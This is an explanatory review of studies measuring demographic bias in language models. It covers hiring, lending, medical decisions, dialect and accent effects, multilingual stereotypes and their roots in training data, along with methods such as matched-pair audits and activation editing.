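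| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Yes or no | White, 2.1 points | Men, 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models, 2024–2026 | Yes or no | Black, up to 3.0 points, or none | Women, up to 5.8 points, or none |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chatbots, 2024–2025 | Yes or no, with company details | Black, up to 12 points | Women, usually by less |
| Bone and colleagues | 10 open models, 2025 or later | Choose one of two | Black, in most models | Women, in most models |
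| Keita and colleagues | 5 older models | Estimate a salary | Inconsistent | Men, 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models, 2026 | Yes or no | None detected | None detected |

Post-training probably explains part of the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan's models were trained further mainly to match related texts, while chatbots also learn to behave as assistants, which can include avoiding discrimination. Bone and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing each chatbot with its base model. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 was 7.1 points less likely to choose a Black candidate than a white one, and after post-training the difference was 0.2 points. IBM's Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against Black candidates to 1.0 in their favour. But without these two models, the average change in the racial gap was close to zero, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

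A model's bias also depends on the task. GPT-4o mini favoured women by 1.8 points in the interview decisions, but when acting as an ordinary recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions, although part of this difference comes from the adjectives. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models often picked the woman from a pair of equally qualified candidates but treated men and women almost equally when they assessed résumés one at a time.

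The prompt can also change the result. An and colleagues (2024) used 820 templates to have models write emails accepting or rejecting applicants. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates varied between templates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows that the language of the job posting also matters when models are applied to recruitment.

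### Editing the model to remove the gap

Instructions against bias failed in realistic prompts, so Karvonen and Marks edited the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads. Activations differ slightly on average between texts about Black and white people, and the edit removes that difference while the model is running.

1. The researchers run the model on short artificial texts about the two groups and average the activations for each group.
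2. They subtract one average from the other, scale the result and set its length to 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. They measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real application, a program moves each activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the averages for white and Black candidates are at 2 and 6, so b is 4. The edit moves an activation at 5.5 back by 1.5 and one at 2.5 forward by 1.5. Both end up at 4, so later calculations can't use this direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers make the same edit for gender and repeat both edits in every layer.

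The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It worked even when the only hint of race was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. Hiding names from a model would not have removed that hint. This result is encouraging because the researchers had derived the direction from a different set of texts.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The researchers tested for bias only between Black and white candidates and between men and women. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

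### Whether stereotyped associations predict decisions

A model can give acceptable answers about a group and still associate it with a stereotype. Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test to measure this. In the version that *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, a model sorts a list of words between two targets, such as a man's name and a woman's name. The score is

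share of the first kind of word given to the stereotyped target + share of the second kind given to the other target − 1.

If a model assigns 8 of 10 office words to the man and 9 of 10 household words to the woman, its score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1, or 0.7. A score of 0 means no overall association. Bai and colleagues found consistent stereotypes in models that showed little bias when tested openly. The 2026 study found that reasoning before answering reduces only some of these associations.

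The forced sorting exaggerates how much a stereotype matters in use, since a recruiter would never ask a model to divide "salary" and "kitchen" between two applicants. A model's decisions can also be the opposite of what its associations suggest. In Törnberg's experiment, most models rated people with Black names as slightly more aggressive, yet every model rated them as more hireable. An auditor who had measured only aggression might have predicted that the models would penalize them in hiring. But Bai and colleagues also found stereotyped choices when models compared two candidates, so an association is a reason to run a decision test, though it can't replace one.

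### Age, disability and religion

Older applicants faced the most consistent penalty in the hiring studies. Bone and colleagues created 760 pairs of candidates across 76 occupations, then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They gave each version to each model 20 times, balancing the order of the candidates. All ten post-trained models chose applicants aged 45 to 58 less often than those aged 22 to 35, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

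Post-training increased the age penalty in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average across all ten. Granite 4, whose racial gap had almost disappeared, went from no age gap to one of 10 points. An employer who used these models would reject older applicants more often than younger ones with the same record, though the models may not be reacting to age itself. Changing only the graduation date leaves an older applicant with the same jobs and skills as someone twenty years younger, and a model might take this as a sign of slow progress.

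If many employers use similar models, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If the models decided independently and each had an even chance of preferring either candidate, about 1% of candidates would be excluded:

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%.

The actual exclusion rates were 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing about qualifications, which is partly what an employer wants. The models also excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, a difference that is harder to defend.

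In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes software for screening job applicants, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against older workers, women and Black applicants. The audits described here did not test Workday's software, and they mostly found bias in favor of women and Black applicants.

There is less evidence on disability, and most of it concerns older models. Glazko and colleagues (2024) added awards and other items related to disability to a résumé. Wilson and Caliskan report that ChatGPT ranked these résumés highest in only 25% of cases, although an extra award should help an applicant. Instructions about fairness reduced the penalty. The recent preference for minority applicants may not extend to disabled people, because developers test most often for bias by race and gender.

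As described earlier, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved more loans for members of minority religions. This is the main result on religion here, but it covers only one model and combines several religions, so the model could still have penalized members of any one of them.

### Combinations of traits

Testing race and gender separately can hide a bias against people with a particular combination. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. If a model scored Black women 2 points higher and Black men 2 points lower than white applicants of the same gender, the average racial gap would be zero with equal numbers of men and women.

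Wilson and Caliskan similarly found that the embedding models' preferences differed much more between Black women and Black men than between white women and white men, so a single figure for the gender gap described neither race well. Combinations of traits also mattered in the study by Bone and colleagues, where exclusion rates for the eight groups ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, mainly because of age.

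An auditor needs more data to examine such combinations. With two races, two genders and two age groups, each combination contains only an eighth of the applications, and there are more comparisons to make.

### Lending

The lending results conflict much as the hiring results do. Arcuschin and colleagues found that several models from 2025 approved more loans for women or ethnic minorities, by up to 6.0 points. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in their 2026 models' loan approvals or applicant ratings.

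The newer models may be fairer, but the studies also indicated the applicant's group differently. Arcuschin and colleagues often stated it in the application, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only names. A model may react more strongly to an explicit statement, or may fail to infer a group from a name. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check which group the models inferred from each name, and they had only 12 credit files. When the models ranked loan applicants, the audit could not rule out gaps smaller than 0.132 places in a list of four.

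Both studies used artificial applications, and neither compared the decisions with who later repaid a loan. The studies can therefore show that a model treats otherwise identical applicants differently, but not whether its decisions are accurate.

### Changing the patient but not the symptoms

Medical audits use the same method with clinical cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how researchers at the New York hospital gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients.

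The same study found that models more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Such a large ratio is unlikely to be due to chance, but the number of patients affected also depends on the starting rate. A sixfold increase could take the rate from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%.

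More care can also harm patients. An unnecessary procedure exposes them to its risks, and an unneeded psychiatric referral can delay treatment for the actual problem.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*, using 500 cases checked by doctors. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's background as much as GPT-4o's did, and seemed to vary more on several measures.

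### Pain care

Human doctors in the United States tend to undertreat pain in Black patients, so a model could have learned to do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models the same cases with patients of four races and two sexes, sometimes stating the group and sometimes signaling it only with a name. They also varied settings such as reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole set.

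The result is strongest for pain ratings. On 50 cases written by clinicians, the difference between groups was less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in all but one of 238 comparisons. The result is much weaker for decisions to prescribe opioids, where the researchers could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in the first part of the study, which covered four models. The models they name, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also date from 2025 or earlier.

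The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. For the same white male patients, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. A hospital that checked only for differences between patient groups could miss the much larger difference between configurations.

However, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated groups differently on the clinician-written cases, and *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen rated women as needing less pain medication. The null result therefore applies only to the models and prompts tested, and does not show that an older system a hospital may still be using is unbiased.

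### Separating bias from random changes

Many medical audits report the flip rate, the share of answers that change when the patient's group changes. This can exaggerate bias, because some answers would change anyway. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage in which changing the patient's gender flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. In another study, six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers repeated the same prompt. Because the studies used different tasks, subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't give a reliable measure of bias, but a flip rate of 10% could be entirely random.

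Adding any label can also change a model's answer. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), adding that the patient was white changed 4.8% of a fine-tuned model's triage decisions, and adding that the patient was Black changed 4.3%. The similar rates suggest that the model's decisions are unstable in general rather than racially biased.

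When the added detail was commercial health insurance, the same model rated 7.7% of cases as less urgent and 0.9% as more urgent. For uninsured patients, the figures were 4.0% and 1.7%. Insurance status is weak evidence of how sick someone is, so this lopsided pattern is a better sign of bias than the flip rate alone.

Even a consistent difference can be too small to matter much. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 recommendations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, based on dental X-rays. All three models' recommendations changed with the patient's race or sex, and the effects passed strict statistical tests. However, the largest effect on any graded answer was less than 6% of the distance from one grade to the next. Claude gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than white patients and Asian patients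 a slightly better one.

### When a difference by sex or age is justified

Treating two patients differently because of a trait is justified if the trait changes the probability of a disease or the effect of a treatment, and that change matters for the decision. Ovarian cancer is a possible cause of a woman's abdominal pain but not of a man's. A patient's age can also change the safe dose of a drug. A patient's income doesn't affect whether a head injury needs a scan.

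Some traits are relevant to only part of a medical decision. Homelessness does not change what a symptom means, but it may make it unsafe to discharge a patient with instructions to rest. The triage study therefore leaves such cases to clinical review instead of counting every change in the model's recommendation as bias.

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing cases in which the trait should make no difference. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians used medical guidelines to write cases that call for the same initial diagnosis in men and women. Models then listed possible diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. If the clinicians were right about the cases, a consistent difference between the lists has no medical justification.

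A correct medical fact can also lead to a bad decision. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models identical neurological symptoms and changed only the patient's sex and age. The table shows how often each model sent young patients to the emergency room.

| Model | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude | 6.7% | 96.7% |
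| GPT | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. They more often suggested a tumour or another growth for men. The difference disappeared when the patients were 65, an age at which that condition is much less likely.

The models correctly suggested that condition more often for young women, but a patient who probably has it could still have something dangerous. Suppose 3% of young women and 8% of young men with these symptoms have a tumour, and doctors send anyone with a risk above 1% for an urgent scan. The women are less likely to have a tumour, but both groups need the scan. Wong therefore recommends that triage systems assess urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis.

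The gaps are far larger than those in the hiring studies, but they come from one set of symptoms chosen to test this problem. They show that a model can make a serious error when the patient is a young woman, but not how often it would do so among patients in a real emergency department.

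## Dialect, accent and language

A model can treat people differently even when a request names no group, because grammar, spelling and word choice are also cues to who wrote it. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models approved more loans for applicants with fluent English or a formal tone. In speech, accent is another cue, and it is harder to hide than a name.

Such cues can lead to bias in two ways. A model may associate a way of writing with a group and judge the writer by a stereotype. If its training data included little of a dialect, as with African American English, it may also misread the request and give a worse answer.

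Dialect bias could affect many users. In *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) say that only 15% of ChatGPT's users are American and that over a billion people speak varieties such as Indian, Nigerian, Irish and African American English. Differences within standard English may matter too. In *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, Dunham (2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. OpenAI's study of names had found a very slight difference in the same direction.

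### What models guess from an ordinary question

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would guess a person's background from a question that contains almost no evidence of it. They gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as how to improve a credit score, and prompted them to infer the writer's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. The right answer was always that the model could not tell.

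GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Some models were careful only about the traits that auditors usually test. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education on more than 95% of questions. Larger models did not consistently decline more often than smaller ones.

The guesses leaned heavily towards people who were male, white, urban, well off and highly educated. The table shows three models' gender guesses. The last column is calculated from the other two.

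| Model | Guessed male | Guessed female | No guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 157 | 53 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 105 | 64 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 73 |

Models guessed that a woman was writing mainly when the question was about care, teaching, hospitality or trip planning. They linked technical subjects and an analytical tone to men, and often the only reason they gave for guessing male was that it was statistically common.

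The researchers asked for a guess, so these rates don't show how often a model guesses in normal use. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient almost eliminated guesses about gender and race, but many guesses about education remained. A model that stops stating a guess may also still act on it.

Panda and colleagues therefore checked whether the guesses matched how three of the models normally answer. They compared each model's ordinary answer with the answers it gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the one for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini guessed male, the average distance was 0.93 to the answer for a man and 0.96 to the answer for a woman. This is weak evidence because the differences are small, and 0.93 is a surprisingly large distance between two answers to the same question. If the figures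 are really similarity scores, the ordinary answer was closer to the one for the gender the model had not guessed.

### Judging one message in several dialects

In the 1960s, linguists developed the matched guise technique to measure prejudice against accents without asking people about it. They played listeners recordings of one speaker saying the same phrase in different accents and had them rate the speaker. The technique works like a matched pair, with the accent as the cue.

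In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English or standard American English and had them make predictions about the writers, without mentioning race. According to Causal Map's summary, the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback removed the prejudice, and the researchers suggested that both might even widen the gap between what a model expresses openly and what it does. The abstract, as given in We Count's *Dialect Prejudice Predicts AI Decisions about People's Character, Employability, and Criminality*, calls this prejudice covert racism, as opposed to openly negative statements about a group.

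These results show an association more than a likely harm, because no court asks a chatbot to choose a death sentence from a few lines of text. The models are also old, but later studies have found similar prejudice in newer ones, including the 31-point penalty in hireability that Törnberg measured for African American English.

Language models also show bias against speakers of dialects that have nothing to do with race. ForkLog describes an analysis of ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1, by Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz. The models described speakers of German dialects such as Bavarian as uneducated, as farm workers and as prone to anger. Burke (2025) reports in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* that models attached stereotypes to dialect speakers in nearly all tests.

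Comparing only African American English and standard American English doesn't show whether a model is reacting to the speaker's race or to the dialect's low prestige. A study at Dalhousie University, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Most speakers of both are Black, but the standard variety has much more prestige. A model should judge the two Nigerian varieties about equally badly if race alone drives its judgements, but should judge the standard variety more favourably if prestige does.

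Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties. They had ten open-weight models judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate, and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "unstable". They found that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

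The study produced over half a million scored observations, but they all come from the same 260 groups of sentences. This makes the evidence look larger than it is, since one awkward translation would affect thousands of observations. Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect because the meaning is the same, but rewriting a sentence can also change its tone.

### Worse answers to the same question

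A model can also give a user worse responses without making any judgement about them. In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that three leading chatbots gave less accurate or less truthful answers, or refused more often, when the user seemed to have weaker English, have less education or live outside the United States. Later tests have mostly varied the language of the request.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typos made the problem worse. Most dialect studies test a model on its own, but this one tested a finished product that customers use.

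*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on reasoning problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, written in both standard American English and African American English. Every family of models did worse on the African American English versions, at every size tested. With about 300 problems per condition, chance could explain a small gap in any one model, but it is unlikely to explain gaps in the same direction across all of them.

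One possible cause is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build it from a corpus, so it uses fewer tokens for common spellings. It may store "building" as a single token but split "buildin'" into three. Across the tokenisers that Yang tested, African American English needed about 7 more tokens per 100 words than standard American English. Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens, but Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer.

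To test whether the tokeniser caused the accuracy gap, Yang split all the text into single characters, so that neither dialect had an advantage. This should have narrowed the gap if the tokeniser were the cause, but the gap widened in five of nine models and narrowed in four, which is what chance would produce. The experiment shows that replacing the tokeniser in a finished model would not help. It can't rule out an effect of the tokeniser during training, because the models had learned from normally split text.

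Yang then used a simple classifier to identify a problem's dialect from the internal numbers at the point where a model gives its answer. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time, and at least 86% of the time with single characters. The model's processing therefore contains information about the dialect, but that doesn't prove that this information lowers accuracy. A model could retain it, perhaps to reply in the same style, and solve the problem equally well.

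Another test compared gradients, the directions in which individual documents change a model's parameters during training. The gradients for the same problem written in two dialects were less alike than those for two unrelated documents in standard English. Yang concludes that dialect text is harder for models to learn from. Part of the difference may be unavoidable, though, because a base model learns to predict the exact words, and the two versions use different ones.

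It is also hard to tell whether two versions of a text mean the same thing. Yang measured this with a separate model that scores similarity in meaning. Unrelated texts scored 0.41 on average, while texts and their versions converted by a program using fixed rules scored above 0.98. Tweets in African American English and their rewrites by people scored 0.92, so the more natural examples were less closely matched.

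### When a model hears an accent

Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) lists places where speech software already affects people. Some employers use it to score recorded interviews on clarity, keywords or sentiment. Schools use it in oral reading tests, doctors use it to write up visits, and courts use it to transcribe proceedings.

Many of these systems turn speech into text before a language model reads it, so an error in the transcript can lead the model to misjudge the speaker even if the model itself has no bias. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. They dispute the common assumption that newer and larger systems steadily close the gaps between accents.

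Newer models can process the sound directly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial models of this kind on spoken comprehension questions.

| Model | General American voices | Mandarin-accented voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | 93.8% | 88.1% | 5.7 |
| Second commercial model | 94.6% | 89.8% | 4.8 |

A fall in accuracy from 94% to 88% nearly doubles the number of errors. Accuracy also differed by 2.5 to 3.2 points between age groups, and both models recognised expressiveness better in women's voices than in men's. The voices seem to have been synthetic, so real accents could produce larger or smaller gaps.

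*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found smaller accent effects when models answered spoken multiple-choice questions. One version of Mistral's Voxtral scored between 78.75% and 80.5% with American, British and Indian voices. Changing the order of the answer options moved its accuracy by up to 5.25 points, far more than changing the accent did. The choice of accents may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, since many people speak British or Indian English as a first or everyday language, while people with a Mandarin accent usually learned English later.

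*RedVox* (2026) compared native and non-native speakers on requests meant to provoke unsafe or unfair replies. Six of eight models treated non-native speakers significantly worse. For most models, however, the effect size was below 0.1, which is usually too small to matter. An effect size of 1 would mean complete separation of the two groups.

Open-ended advice may be more sensitive to accent than questions with fixed answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) collected 2,880 spoken exchanges in six accents and used a language model to rate the replies. LFM2-Audio's replies to a southern British accent were rated 0.59 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than its replies to an Eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points. The models were equally polite across accents, and 88% of direct comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie, so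 a user would have little reason to suspect that someone else was getting better advice. When the rating model ranked replies directly, those to Eastern European and Chinese accents most often came last, but these differences were not statistically significant.

*VIBE* (2026) also found the most accent bias in advice. In a test with 24 non-native speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviewing job candidates, so an auditor who tested only hiring would miss most of the bias. Models ranked similarly on a separate set of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76, so a model's accent bias seems fairly stable.

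### Stories in ten languages

Most audits use English, although people often use the same model in dozens of languages. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian. Six of the seven researchers work for Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as a specialist in AI security. Giskard sells AI testing, so it benefits when people worry about bias. The team published its code, stories and ratings, so others can check the results.

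Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as being an immigrant, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model chose everything else. Three language models then recorded the character's other traits, and a program looked for traits that appeared together unusually often. Its measure was lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

If 10% of all characters work in the arts but 30% of non-binary characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant.

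This left 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as older people being retired. To decide which were harmful, the researchers had 247 people in Britain rate them, with about eight people rating each one. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. About 15% met this threshold.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model made non-binary characters work in the arts and creative industries unusually often. Twelve linked Jewish characters to finance, and ten made high-income characters Jewish. Models that users rated as stronger did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced harmful associations despite near-perfect scores on the BBQ benchmark.

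The associations also changed with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. They linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A few harmful associations appeared in all ten languages, including one between women and administrative support jobs. Harmful associations about a minority were generally more common in the languages of countries where that minority lives.

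This pattern suggests that models learn some stereotypes from text in each language instead of carrying them all over from English. But the stereotypes probably differ less between languages than the study suggests. Each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language, one for each situation. With so few stories and such a strict test, an association could be equally strong in every language and still pass the test in only two or three. The British raters may also have missed insults that people in India or Ukraine would recognise.

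Prompts that forbade stereotypical portrayals reduced the number of harmful associations, but prompts that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did not. A developer who adds a general request for fairness may therefore achieve very little.

### Comparing languages, countries and kinds of stereotype

Translating a test from English can produce sentences that nobody would write in the other language. Sun (2026) avoided this in *From Language to Country to Valence* by collecting 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French or German and translating only the search terms. Three native speakers judged that all the posts contain a stereotype about gender, race or religion.

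Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, chose between the stereotyped version of each post and one that reversed it. For gender, Sun removed both the person and the occupation from the sentence, because a word such as the Spanish "ingeniera" would otherwise reveal that the engineer is a woman. Each model answered ten times per post. The score was

imbalance = |number of stereotyped choices − 5| / 5.

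A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and one that splits its answers evenly scores 0. The table shows the averages for the six models.

| Language | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| French | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.317 |
| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| German | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.350 |

Religion scored highest in every language. Spanish had the highest score for gender, and German for race and religion. Scores also varied between countries that share a language. Posts from Australia scored 0.279 and those from Canada 0.220, while posts from Mexico scored 0.329 and those from Spain 0.301.

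The formula ignores direction, so these figures are not a ranking of prejudice. A model would score 0.6 whether it chose the stereotype eight times out of ten or rejected it eight times out of ten. A model that chose every answer by coin toss would score 0.246 on average, which is about the average for the six models in English.

The lowest scores are also suspicious. If a model's ten answers to each post were independent, its average score over a thousand posts could not fall much below 0.246, whatever its bias. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.172 for gender in English, so its answers must have depended on one another or on the layout of the question. One possible reason is the order of the options. Sun balanced that order, so a model that always picked the first option would choose the stereotype five times out of ten and score a perfect 0. The commercial models' lower scores may therefore partly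 reflect choosing by position.

Sun also compared stereotypes by valence (flattering or hostile). For gender in English, hostile stereotypes scored 0.293 and flattering ones 0.200, and hostile stereotypes scored higher in all six models. This means the models answer more consistently about hostile stereotypes, but they could be consistently accepting or rejecting them. The hostile and flattering posts also covered different subjects, as did posts from different countries. The audit is best used to choose which languages and topics to examine more closely.

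### Why corrections aimed at names may not reach dialect

Developers and outside researchers usually test for bias with names or explicit group labels, so post-training may teach a model to be careful when those cues appear. That care would not extend to a message whose only cue is a dialect word such as "ain't", so the model could keep the association it learned in pre-training between the dialect and a stereotype.

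Törnberg's results fit this explanation well, since the models favoured Black names but penalised the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues' finding that human feedback did not remove dialect prejudice also fits, as do the ratings in *StereoTales*, where the models judged how harmful the associations were. The models rated associations about gender, which developers have tested for years, as more harmful than human raters did, and associations about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful.

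The German results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the bias survives because the cue is hidden. When the researchers told the models that a text was in dialect, the bias grew. It should have shrunk if an explicit label made models avoid bias. The explanation can still hold in a modified form, in which naming a group reduces bias only if developers trained the model to avoid bias against that group. Few developers are likely to have tested for prejudice against Bavarians.

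A model that solves fewer mathematics problems in African American English may do so because the text is harder for it to process, not because of a stereotype. In 93% of Yang's matched texts, the models were less certain of the next token in the African American English version. Training a model not to stereotype would not remove that difficulty, and training it on more dialect text might improve its accuracy without changing its stereotypes about the speakers.

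Post-training may add to the problem. It often relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Yang found that reward models gave higher scores to words unique to African American English when the words appeared alone, but often gave the dialect lower scores when it appeared in a full piece of reasoning. The size of the penalty depended on the task and the model. An auditor who tested only isolated words would have concluded that these reward models favoured the dialect.

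None of these studies measured one model's responses to both names and dialect throughout post-training. If the explanation is right, the gap for names should shrink or reverse during post-training while the gap for dialect stays roughly the same. If both gaps shrank together, the difference Törnberg found would need another cause, such as dialect being a much stronger cue than a name.

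## Tracing a bias back to data and training

Measuring a gap between groups doesn't show where it came from. A developer who wants to shrink the gap needs to know, because rebalancing the corpus will do little if the gap arose in post-training. Tracing a gap to its source requires the training text as well as the model, so most studies use small open models, nearly all with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Counts from the corpus predict a large part of a model's bias on gender and occupation, but there is much less evidence on race.

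### Gender and jobs in one corpus and its models

The most direct approach is to count a pattern in the corpus and then look for the same pattern in the model's output. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this for 220 occupations in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, using OLMo 7B and Dolma, the open corpus it was trained on. They sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

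They then collected more than 3 million texts about these occupations from the base model and two post-trained versions. They measured skew as the distance from an even split, so 0 means half men and half women, and 0.5 means only one gender. The average skew is 0.25 in Dolma, or a typical split of 75 to 25, and 0.35 in the base model, or a split of 85 to 15.

| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | After instruction tuning | After further training on preferred answers |
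|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the corpus's pattern. Post-training raised women's share in most occupations. This removed nearly all the skew in computing at first, but created one in care work, where the corpus had been almost balanced. The last model's average is the same as Dolma's, but it over-represents women in most occupations, while Dolma under-represents them. Men's jobs still had fewer women than other jobs.

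Part of the exaggeration may come from the counting rule, because Thaler and colleagues discarded every generated text that contained both male and female words. Suppose each text mentions two people, and each person has a 75% chance of being a man. About 56% of the texts would then be all male and 6% all female, so discarding the mixed ones would turn a 75/25 split into 90/10. Most of the generated texts probably follow one person, so the actual effect should be smaller. The comparison with the two post-trained models is also imperfect, because the base model completed unfinished sentences while they answered questions.

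### How much of the bias co-occurrence predicts

The best estimate of how closely a model follows its data comes from image models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train such models. Programs found about 200 million people in the images and labelled their apparent gender and race. The researchers also compiled more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they took the images with that word in the caption that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women.

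The researchers then measured the same associations in CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. For Stable Diffusion, they generated up to 100 usable pictures per word and counted the women. Across all the words, women's share in the data and in the generated pictures had a correlation of 0.80. Squaring this shows that a straight line accounts for 64% of the differences between words. For CLIP, it accounted for 57% to 71%, depending on which photographs the researchers used to test the model.

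Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that co-occurrence predicts 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias. The figure measures how well the data predict which words lean male or female, but not whether the model leans further than the data. A model that exactly doubled every skew in its data would score 100%, because a straight line would still fit perfectly. The figure is therefore not the share of their bias that the models copied from the data.

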